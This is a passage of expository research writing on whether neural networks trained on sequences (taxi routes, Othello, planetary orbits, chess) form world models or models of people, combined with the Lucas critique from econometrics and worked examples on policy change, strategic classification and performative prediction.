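Nearly all the networks' top predictions were legal turns. When the network trained on shortest routes had to connect new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But legal predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. If Connect Four had seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and play continued until the board was full, a program that always gave every column a probability of one seventh would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, despite having no information about the board.

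Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. They also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, which had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a much better map, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the result.

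Detours also made the shortest-route network produce more invalid routes. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% replaced, the share fell to 6%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reply that a network whose outputs produce a bad map may still have an accurate map inside it and lose track of its position. They could decode 99.6% of intersections from the random-walk network with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the network's activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the goal. In 200 cases, the network's next move was correct for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used randomly chosen intersections. The network also encoded most of the streets between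 intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to crowding. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, another's can take over. This happened especially late in long routes that were still far from the goal. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that had produced the bad map. When they strengthened the correct signal after each move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test to avoid trips that needed longer planning than the training data, so that planning failures would not look like errors in the map.

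This reply is convincing for the random-walk network but not for the others. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 13% of intersections with the same accuracy. That network was smaller and had far less data, but a network as large as the random-walk one, trained on the varied shortest routes, reached only 17%. Random walks include many wrong turns, which show how the streets connect, while efficient routes omit most of those turns. Records of human behaviour are usually more like the efficient routes, since they rarely show what people would do in situations they avoid. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, while the one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board.

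### Why a successful probe can mislead

A linear probe on the shortest-route network identified the current intersection 91% of the time, although the network did poorly on the other tests. Probe results can be misleading even when researchers compare the trained network with an untrained one.

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its *selectivity*. On the language model ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy but also got 92.8% of the random labels right, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on parts of speech,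 at 97.2%, but got only 71.2% of the random labels right, a selectivity of 26 points.

A probe for human traits has the same weakness if the same people appear in both the data used to fit it and the data used to test it. The probe might identify each person and output the label it was fitted to for them. Fitting and testing the probe on traits assigned to each person at random would reveal this, because a probe that identifies individuals would still do well.

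A network can also contain information that does not affect its behaviour. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that, in one set of cases where a language model had chosen the wrong answer, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) studied a network tuned to transcribe speech. A probe could identify the speaker from the upper layers better than a baseline. But when the researchers reconstructed the activations from known features of the recordings, the speaker's identity contributed very little.

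Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether a network uses the information that probes can read from its activations. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. Probes could read how many brackets were open, but removing that information from the activations had almost no effect on the predictions. Blocking the network's link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random link. Further tests suggested that the removed information helps the network to find the right partner at an earlier step, so calling it "unused" would be too strong.

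A probe's weights don't show which features affect the model's answers either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true statement. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed the model's true-or-false answers about a third as often as removing features chosen using information about how active they were.

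None of these results counts against the edits to Othello boards or to the taxi's position, which changed the forecasts as expected.

### Planets and the inductive-bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduce an inductive-bias probe, which tests how a network generalises when it learns something new, without looking at its activations. For Othello, they create a small dataset by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that different move sequences leading to the same board share a label. They train a copy of the network on a few examples and record its answers for other sequences, then repeat this with many sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, each copy should give the same answer to sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers to sequences that lead to different boards.

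Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predict a planet's position very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions in new ones had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained copies of it on 100 small datasets whose outputs depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

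The researchers also trained the network to predict the strength of the force and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was possible with the right information.

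In Othello, the networks tended to treat two boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to report the board, the reported board often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. A predictor of people might similarly treat two people as alike if they are likely to do the same thing next for different reasons, provided the resulting errors in its later forecasts are too small for training to correct.

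The networks had still learned something useful about the board. When transformers were trained to judge which colour had more discs, one that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. Vafa and colleagues show that the transformer trained on moves had a model of the board, but an incomplete one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the set-up for the planetary result. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols were close together in space. It learned this only partly; a linear fit from the symbols' embeddings to the true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

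The amount of the past that the network could use affected what it learned. With 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. A network with two positions has few alternatives to computing the force, because the next position is roughly where the planet would drift without any force, plus a term proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues did not test whether these predictions depended on what the probes found.

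The networks with more context, which had learned the ellipse, also predicted positions many steps ahead more accurately. An ellipse is a real feature of the orbit, so these networks did model the planet's motion, but training for accuracy had not favoured a model based on the force that causes it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that only fits curves to past motion will fail in situations unlike its training data, where a network that represents the force could still predict correctly.

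## The case from economics: past behaviour does not reveal how people will respond to change

Long before anyone trained a neural network, economists were dealing with models that fit the past and then failed. Their problem is harder than the planetary one because people, unlike planets, act on expectations and revise them when circumstances change.

### Relations that survive a change

In a 1938 memorandum for a conference on Jan Tinbergen's statistical work on business cycles, the economist Ragnar Frisch introduced the idea of an "autonomous" relation, one that continues to hold when other parts of the economy change. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, developed the idea and explained it with a car. A driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between pedal position and top speed. That relation is enough for driving at a chosen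 speed on that road, but it does not explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold after such a change, so they are more autonomous.

The same thing happens with equations. Suppose consumers buy a − p units of a good at price p, where a depends on their income, and firms supply p units. The market clears when a − p = p, so sales are a/2. An economist could use this formula to forecast sales from income without modelling consumers and firms separately. Now suppose the government taxes each unit by 2. Firms keep only p − 2 per unit and supply p − 2 units, so sales fall to a/2 − 1. The old formula now predicts too many sales, although consumers still buy a − p units at price p. Haavelmo calls such a formula *confluent*, because it combines several relations and can fail when any of them changes.

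The data alone don't show which relations are autonomous. Haavelmo called finding them an art, and thought it required knowledge of how the economy works. He also thought that because observed relations are often simpler than theory predicts, they tempt economists to discard parts of the theory that seem unnecessary, including parts that would have explained why a relation later broke down. Training a neural network to forecast creates a similar pressure to leave out whatever the training data don't seem to require.

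In 1953, Jacob Marschak used the example of a taxed firm to work out when a forecaster needs to know the underlying relations. If the tax rate has never changed and never will, the firm's past output is enough to forecast its future output. If the rate has varied, the forecaster can fit output to the rate. The forecaster needs to know the firm's costs and its customers' demand only when the tax is outside past experience. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) credits this line of work at the Cowles Commission, a research group that Marschak had directed, with giving economics the notion of a "policy invariant" relation, which stays the same when policy changes.

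### The Phillips curve

The best-known failure of such a relation concerns inflation and unemployment. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a curve fitted to British data from 1861 to 1957, showing that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States in 1960 and described it as a menu of choices between inflation and unemployment. The data fitted for a while, with US unemployment falling from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 as inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%.

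In the late 1960s Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear once people expected the higher inflation. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%, a combination that the old curve ruled out. Changed expectations may have caused this, but so may oil prices, which had roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Many Keynesian economists gave such events more weight than expectations.

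Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), showed how a trade-off could appear in the data and still be useless to a government. In his model, producers see the price of their own good but not the general price level. If the price of their good rises, demand for it may have grown, which makes it worth producing more. But all prices may have risen, in which case it isn't. Producers who can't tell the difference attribute part of any unexpected rise to their own market. Averaged over all markets, this gives

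output = normal output + wβ × (inflation − expected inflation),

where β is how strongly producers respond to an apparent rise in their relative price. The weight w is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value.

Suppose that β is 1, that the two variances are equal, making w 0.5, and that people expect 2% inflation. Output is then 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in a year with none. An economist who studied this record would find a stable trade-off. If the government then aimed for 4% every year, people would come to expect 4% and output would return to normal. If inflation also became more erratic and σ² tripled, w would fall to 0.25 and surprises would have half their former effect.

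Economists had tested Friedman's and Phelps's claim by simulating permanently higher inflation in fitted models, and output stayed higher in these simulations. Lucas explained why the simulations could not test the claim. Suppose that 60% of any change in inflation carries over to the next year. With the numbers above, the fitted equation has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. It therefore implies that 5 extra points of inflation every year would raise output permanently by 5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1%, although the permanent effect is zero in the economy that produced the data.

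### Lucas's argument in numbers

Lucas's general argument is that the equations in an econometric model come from people's decision rules, and that the best decision rule depends on the behaviour of whatever people have to forecast. He concludes that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". More data would not solve the problem, because the policy change alters the true relation itself.

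For example, suppose that a marketing board influences the price of wheat. Let x be how far this year's price is above normal, in dollars a tonne, and x′ the same for next year. Then

x′ = ρx + noise,

where ρ is the share of the difference that carries over under the board's rule. Farmers care about next year's price, when they will sell the crop, and plant θ extra fields for every dollar by which they expect it to exceed the normal price. The noise averages zero, so if they understand the board's rule,

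y = θ × (expected x′) = θρx,

where y is the number of extra fields. With θ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the record shows y = 1.8x. When the price is 10 dollars above normal, farmers expect it to be 9 dollars above normal next year and plant 18 extra fields.

The board then starts storing and releasing grain to steady the price, and ρ falls to 0.2. As with the shopkeepers and the central bank, people's aims stay the same but the relation changes, here to y = 0.4x. At x = 10, they now expect next year's price to be only 2 dollars above normal and plant 4 extra fields, while the old fit still predicts 18.

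Errors of this size can arise in realistic cases, such as Lucas's example of a tax credit for firms that buy new machinery. Economists had estimated the credit's effect as if firms expected it to be permanent. But governments used it temporarily to fight recessions, which gave firms a reason to buy machines before it ended. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, introducing it would raise the stock of machines that firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. This calculation assumes that firms adjust within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic figure to be somewhat smaller.

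The other example is consumer spending. People with unsteady incomes treat part of any rise as temporary, so a model fitted to their past spending forecasts a slow response to any rise, even a permanent one. Suppose that people spend 90% of what they consider their permanent income, that their discount factor is 0.95, and that the weight they give to past incomes shrinks by 40% with each year further back. If their annual income rises by $1,000 and stays there, Lucas's formula for the fitted model predicts that they will spend an extra $387 in the first year, $592 in the second and $715 in the third. If they know from the start that the rise is permanent, they spend an extra $900 a year from the first year.

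### Habit or expectation

Suppose instead that the wheat farmers never think about next year. They plant 1.8 extra fields for every dollar because their parents did. The two accounts agree completely under the first rule and disagree under the second:

| How farmers decide | Slope when ρ = 0.9 | Slope when ρ = 0.2 | Extra fields at x = 10 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation: y = 2 × expected x′ | 1.8 | 0.4 | 4 |
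| Habit: y = 1.8x | 1.8 | 1.8 | 18 |

If farmers act out of habit, the old fit still predicts well after the change, and the economist who carefully modelled their expectations forecasts badly. A longer record from the first regime can't show whether farmers act on habit or expectations, because both explanations give the same y for every x.

Data from the second regime would distinguish the two explanations, although not always immediately. If the new slope were 1.1, half the farmers might be acting from habit, or all of them might be looking ahead but still believe that 55% of any difference carries over, since 2 × 0.55 is also 1.1. Forward-looking farmers would keep adjusting as they learned, so later years would show which explanation was right.

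Some records contain the necessary evidence without any change of regime. Suppose that the board, while still following its old rule, once announces that it will release grain and that next year's price will be only 3 dollars above normal. If this year's price is 10 dollars above normal, farmers who look ahead plant 6 extra fields and those who follow habit plant 18. Comparisons between people can also help. In Friedman's theory of spending, the share of an extra dollar of income that people spend is

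k × var(permanent income) / (var(permanent income) + var(temporary income)),

where k is the share of permanent income that they spend. People with unsteadier incomes should therefore spend less of each extra dollar, and Lucas considered tests of this across groups the most striking confirmation of the theory.

When a record comes from one regime and contains no such variation, a predictor can be accurate without modelling the agents, so its accuracy doesn't show that it models them. A network that has learned only the number 1.8 receives the same penalty as one that represents what farmers want, what they expect and what the board does. The low penalty doesn't rule out a model of the farmers either. The same argument doesn't apply to a network trained on many regimes, because 1.8 would no longer fit the whole record.

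This is less pessimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, under which no amount of behaviour can reveal what people want. Economists can infer more because they assume that θ is the same in both regimes and, usually, that people have *rational expectations*, meaning that their forecasts match how the regime behaves.

### Forecasting without intervening

Lucas called the success of the forecasters of his time "unquestioned" and thought his conclusion mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts, so he was not arguing that models without structure forecast badly. But he noticed that the forecasters didn't treat their equations as permanent. They ignored data from before 1947, refitted their models often, and shifted the equations to compensate when recent errors all went in the same direction. Lucas suggested that they were tracking relations that drifted, partly because people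 were adapting their decision rules.

Tracking works in the wheat example too. Suppose a forecaster corrects 20% of the error in the estimated slope every year. Ten years after the board's change, the estimate is 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.55, and the forecasts are fairly good again. But the forecaster has learned nothing about why farmers changed and would need another ten years to adjust after the next change. A board also can't use this method to predict the effect of a new rule before adopting it.

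*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces this kind of forecasting back to the astronomer Edmond Halley. In 1693 Halley used birth and death records from the city of Breslau to estimate the chance of dying at each age, without any theory of why people died. These estimates could be used to price annuities, which pay the buyer a fixed sum every year for life. The English crown had been selling annuities at 14 times the yearly payment, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old.

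Lucas's problem does not arise for Halley's table, because deaths in Breslau didn't depend on the table, but it would arise for a forecast of how long annuity buyers live. Prices that varied with age would attract different buyers, so a record of buyers under the single price would no longer be a good guide to how long buyers live.

### Small changes and announced ones

The effects of some interventions may also be safe to forecast from past data. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, define a modest intervention as one that doesn't significantly shift people's beliefs about which policy regime they are in. In their theoretical model, regimes switch at random and people have to infer the current one. They also estimated a model of US monetary policy since the Second World War and found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers were modest, so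 a linear model could forecast their effects reliably. These effects were still large enough to matter economically.

The wheat farmers show how this can happen. Suppose they give a 5% chance to the board having adopted the new rule, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 dollars, and x is 10. They expect next year's x to be 9 under the old rule and 2 under the new one. If the board lowers it to 8, they use Bayes' rule and become even surer of the old rule, because 8 is about 79 times as likely under it. They plant 14.4 extra fields, as the old fit predicts. If the board lowers it to 3, which is about 79 times as likely under the new rule, the probability of the new rule rises from 5% to 81%. They now expect x to be about 1 in the following year and plant 2 extra fields, while the old fit predicts 5.4.

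A series of small surprises can add up to a large one. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, notes that the assumption of unchanged beliefs is least plausible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction, because people may take them as a change of regime. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, faced this problem when they calculated how the Federal Reserve should have set interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. Their answer required large surprises in consecutive quarters, and they admit this makes it less credible that people would have been surprised every time.

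They also consider policies that the authority announces in advance, building on 2023 work by Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf and by Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters. That work showed that in many linear models a researcher can forecast the effects of a new rule without estimating people's aims, but only after measuring how people respond to several distinct kinds of policy shock, such as news about policy at different future dates.

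In the wheat example, this means fitting planting to *announced* prices instead of current ones. If the board has sometimes announced next year's price in advance, the record shows two extra fields for every announced dollar above normal. Under the new rule, the board would announce a price 2 dollars above normal when x is 10, so the fit correctly gives 4 extra fields. This reduced-form model works because the record includes variation in announced prices. It still requires that the rule affect farmers only through the prices they expect, and Wang relies on a similar condition.

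### Whether the deep parameters stay fixed

The structural approach depends on finding quantities that don't change with policy. Economists call these "deep" parameters and usually look for them in people's preferences and in technology. In the wheat example, the deep parameter is θ.

Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, argue that preferences can change too. Their example is a new fuel tax. People will drive less because fuel costs more, and they may save more because they see the tax as a sign of trouble ahead, which is the kind of effect Lucas had in mind. But the tax might also make people care more about the environment, or start a protest that grows as people see others join, so that fuel use falls much further than the price alone would explain. Castañeda and Guerrero propose modelling how norms form instead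 of treating them as fixed numbers. This still assumes that the process that forms them is stable. Haavelmo had already pointed out that autonomy is relative, because any set of relations might follow from a more basic one.

A parameter may still be useful even if it isn't perfectly stable. If the steadier price led farmers to lower θ from 2 to 1.5, they would plant 3 extra fields at x = 10. The structural forecast of 4 would be wrong, but much closer than 18.

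Heckman judged the record of structural models in practice "at best, mixed" and wrote that economic data had not yielded many stable structural parameters. Models that used less economic theory described the data more accurately but were harder to interpret and less suited to forecasting the effects of new policies. He regarded the tension between describing data accurately and forecasting the effects of untried policies as a lasting legacy of the Cowles Commission's work.

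Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon showed that the logic of Lucas's critique also applies to the strategy that he and Thomas Sargent recommended for evaluating policy. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* takes up their point. One reason is that people who form rational expectations should allow for changes of regime before they happen. Suppose that the wheat farmers had always seen a 10% chance that the board would switch to the new rule in the coming year. Their expected ρ would have been 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and the slope 1.66 instead of 1.8. An economist who divided 1.66 by the observed ρ of 0.9 would get 1.84 for θ, although the true value is 2.

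### How much the critique matters in practice

Tests of the critique on real economies have given mixed results. Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched the literature that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that the critique applied to actual models. Glenn Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined why reduced-form models of the US economy had seemed stable despite changes in monetary policy. He found that past policy changes were too small to shift these models much, even if people did look ahead. Similarly, in the wheat example, if ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the slope falls only from 1.8 to 1.7, which would be hard to detect in noisy data.

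The tests may be weak. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which people changed their decision rules after a change of policy. The effect was large enough to matter, but a standard test often failed to detect it in samples of realistic length. Failing to find the effect in real data is therefore only modest evidence against it.

Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, accuse Lucas of overstating a valid point. They say economists came to believe they could not estimate the effects of a policy that responds to the economy, which delayed useful work on such policies until the 1990s. Lucas's paper makes a more limited claim. He thought no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, but he wrote that forecasts for fixed rules that people understand were "entirely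 operational", though more demanding.

### The critique in machine learning

In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) applies the critique to machine learning. He often flew between Philadelphia and Boston, and would buy a business-class ticket if it was cheap enough. Otherwise he bought an economy ticket and hoped for a free upgrade. An airline could learn from its records how passengers like him respond to the price of business class. But if it changed its upgrade rules to favour passengers like him who buy expensive long-haul tickets, his chance of a free upgrade would improve, and the most he would pay for business class would fall. He argues that machine learning on the old records could not show how much his behaviour would change, and that the airline needs an economic model with stable parameters such as his aversion to risk.

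He accepts that machine learning can help with experimental data and with estimating structural models. But experiments have limits. An airline can't keep changing its upgrade rules without annoying its customers, and a central bank can't change interest rates just to see what happens.

His example works for a predictor trained on one airline's records under one set of rules. His general claim is less secure because he treats machine-learning models as reduced-form "by construction", and a neural network need not be. Records from many airlines with different rules would also contain some of the missing variation, though experiments would have to show whether networks use it.

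In these examples an authority or a company changes the rules, and the forecaster only observes. Machine-learning researchers have also studied cases in which people respond to the predictor itself. *Strategic classification* concerns people who alter what a classifier sees in order to get a better decision. Moritz Hardt and colleagues described it in *Strategic Classification* (2016) as a game in which the designer publishes a classifier f first. A person whose true features are x then presents the features x′ that maximise

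f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the value of the resulting decision to that person and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′.

Suppose a bank finds in its records that 95% of borrowers with three or more accounts repay their loans, compared with 85% of those with two and 75% of those with one. It decides to lend only to people with at least three. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant and opening an account costs $40, so everyone with one or two accounts opens enough to qualify. Opening accounts doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. If the three groups are equally large, the repayment rate among approved applicants is 85%, not the 95% in the bank's records.

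The bank can solve this by requiring five accounts. People with two accounts don't apply because they would have to spend $120 to qualify, while those with three spend $80 and do. But the bank can only work out the right number in advance if it knows what applicants want and what the changes cost them, which amounts to a small structural model. Requiring five accounts also makes reliable borrowers pay for accounts they don't need.

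*Performative prediction* is the more general case, in which using a predictor changes the data that it is supposed to predict, whether or not anyone is trying to influence it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave it a formal definition in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(m) be the distribution of outcomes when model m is in use, and ℓ(z, m) the penalty that m incurs on outcome z. Ordinary training treats the distribution as fixed. When the designers retrain on the data that their last model produced, they choose

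mₙ₊₁ = the m that minimises the average of ℓ(z, m) over z drawn from D(mₙ).

A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model, which is then the best predictor of the behaviour it causes.

For example, suppose a museum publishes a forecast of the waiting time, and a long forecast keeps visitors away. If the forecast is m minutes, the real wait is 50 − 0.5m minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a wait of 40. The museum corrects its forecast to 40, and the wait falls to 30. The next forecast of 30 produces a wait of 35, and with further corrections the forecast settles at about 33 minutes, where it matches the real wait. If visitors react more strongly, so that the wait is 50 − 1.2m, the same procedure gives forecasts of 20, 26, 18.8 and 27.4 minutes, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the penalty, retraining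 converges when the data respond weakly enough to the model.

When the forecasts do converge, they are accurate, but the museum still has no model of its visitors. To publish an accurate forecast on the first day, it would have to know how visitors respond to forecasts.

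## Chess: whether a model stores and uses the player's skill

Testing whether a predictor models people is easier when someone has already measured them. Online chess sites measure each player's skill with a rating, usually called an Elo rating, which goes up after wins and down after losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the points in their games. Researchers can train a network on the moves alone, then check whether its activations contain an estimate of the rating. They can also give a network the rating as an input and study what changes inside it.

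### Estimating skill from the moves

Karvonen's 16 million games came from the public database of Lichess, a chess site, and were written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". A 16-layer network trained to continue this text made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won more often than it lost against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Memorization does not explain this, because all 100 games in a sample of its play had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

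Karvonen first fitted a linear probe to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35, when a game contains a reasonable amount of evidence. The average error was 150 points. A probe on an untrained network had an error of only 215, because most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. A second probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050, with those in between left out. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on an untrained one. For a smaller network with 8 layers, the accuracies were 88.6% trained and 70.2% untrained.

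In Karvonen's result, only the extra 21 percentage points over the untrained network are due to training. The untrained network's score suggests that the raw text already contains clues to skill. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used such clues, building models from how often short sequences of moves occur in the games of seven skill groups. From the first 16 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), they put players in the correct group up to 31.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven equal groups.

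The probe for skill was most accurate at the network's last layer, while the probe for the board was most accurate at layer 12 of 16. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some possible moves while separately estimating the player's skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects. This difference in layers is weak evidence on its own, because skill probes on untrained networks also became more accurate with depth, which Karvonen could not explain.

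### Changing the estimate

To find out whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting *skill vector* to the activations should make the network predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. Karvonen kept the changes small enough that over 98% of moves were still legal, and had each version play 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. With a draw counting as half a win, the 16-layer network had these win rates:

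| Starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The fall from 69.6% to 11.9% could reflect damage to the network, because almost any damage would make it lose more often. The high rate of legal moves rules out crude damage, but Karvonen reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size. Damage is a much less plausible explanation for the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%.

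Karvonen explains the rise by suggesting that 20 random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The skill probe's results support this, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector recovered about half of the win rate the network lost on the scrambled boards. The network could therefore play these positions considerably better than it did, and part of its poor play came from its low estimate of the players' skill. The vector had little to recover on the normal board. The training games had an average rating of 1690, above the network's own strength, so the network was probably already playing about as well as it could.

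A vector taken from the probe itself raised the win rate on scrambled boards to 42.2%, almost as much as the difference between averages did. The direction the probe uses to read the player's skill therefore also affects the moves. The probe's accuracy alone would not have shown this, because Emneby and colleagues found with birth years that an accurate probe can pick out a direction that has no effect on the output.

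So there is good evidence that the player's skill can be decoded from the network and that the network uses it. However, the win rate measures how strong the network's moves are, not whether they resemble those of people at that level. If the network had a good model of weak players, subtracting the vector should make it play the particular bad moves they choose. Karvonen did not compare the altered network's moves with those of weak players.

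### Giving the network the rating

Maia-2 is a network trained to predict the moves that people play, including their mistakes. It receives the current position and both players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It therefore doesn't need to infer the ratings, and it has little evidence for doing so because it doesn't receive any earlier moves. Researchers can change only the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights the same, which would be impossible with a person.

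Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, used this to investigate why Maia-2 predicts bad moves when the rating is low. At a low rating, the network might contain less information about the position, such as whether a bishop is attacking a knight. Or it might contain the same information but give it less influence over the predicted move.

They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2's top prediction was a blunder at the lowest rating but became the best move at some higher rating and remained so at every rating above that. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They wrote programs to label each position with 172 yes-or-no concepts. Most of these record whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others include whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at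 once, and whether a player has a legal move that captures the queen. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rated prediction failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-rated prediction dealt with correctly.

Linear probes recovered the concepts with an average accuracy of about 96%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating, and for a typical concept its standard deviation across the 11 bands was 0.57 percentage points. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still right about 93% of the time at the lowest, so the high accuracy didn't depend on finding a new direction in each band.

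Jiao and colleagues then tested whether this information was enough to produce better moves. They froze the whole network except its final layer, which turns 1,024 activations into a score for each move, and retrained that layer to output the best move, separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough data. On new positions, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest band, below 1200, and from 89.4% to 91.2% in the highest band they tested. When they trained the final layer only on activations from the highest rating, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. The final layer can only take weighted sums of the activations, so most of the information needed for these moves must have been in the activations at the low rating too.

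They also amplified internal features associated with each concept, without changing the weights. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen features. The accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point.

### What the simulated novice lacks

When Maia-2 predicts that a novice will leave a knight to be captured, its activations still contain the information that the knight is under attack, so the simulated novice's error doesn't come from a lack of that information. A real novice who makes the same move may not have noticed the attack. Maia-2 may therefore copy a novice's moves without representing a novice's ignorance. Jiao and colleagues make a related point about teachers who might use a simulated student to find out what real students know: a simulation that makes typical student errors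 doesn't necessarily have a student's knowledge.

But a predictor that represented a person's ignorance would also need to represent the fact the person missed. In Andreas's story about the vacuum chamber, GPT-3's continuation had to distinguish between how the objects fall and what Pat expected. Similarly, a good model of a novice would represent both the attack on the knight and the novice's failure to see it. Jiao and colleagues probed only for facts about the board, so their results don't show whether the model separately represents what the player has noticed.

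One sign of such a representation would be an effect on several predictions at once. For example, a player who has overlooked a bishop might leave a knight where the bishop can take it, then put the queen on the same diagonal a move later. Maia-2 is poorly suited to testing for this because it receives only one position at a time, so it can't use the first mistake to help predict the second.

Some of the stability is also to be expected from Maia-2's design. The rating enters only in the attention layers, after the first part of the network has processed the board, so any concept computed in that first part is the same at every rating and would disappear only if later layers removed it. Jiao and colleagues report no probes on an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 96% comes from training, but their comparison between ratings doesn't depend on knowing that.

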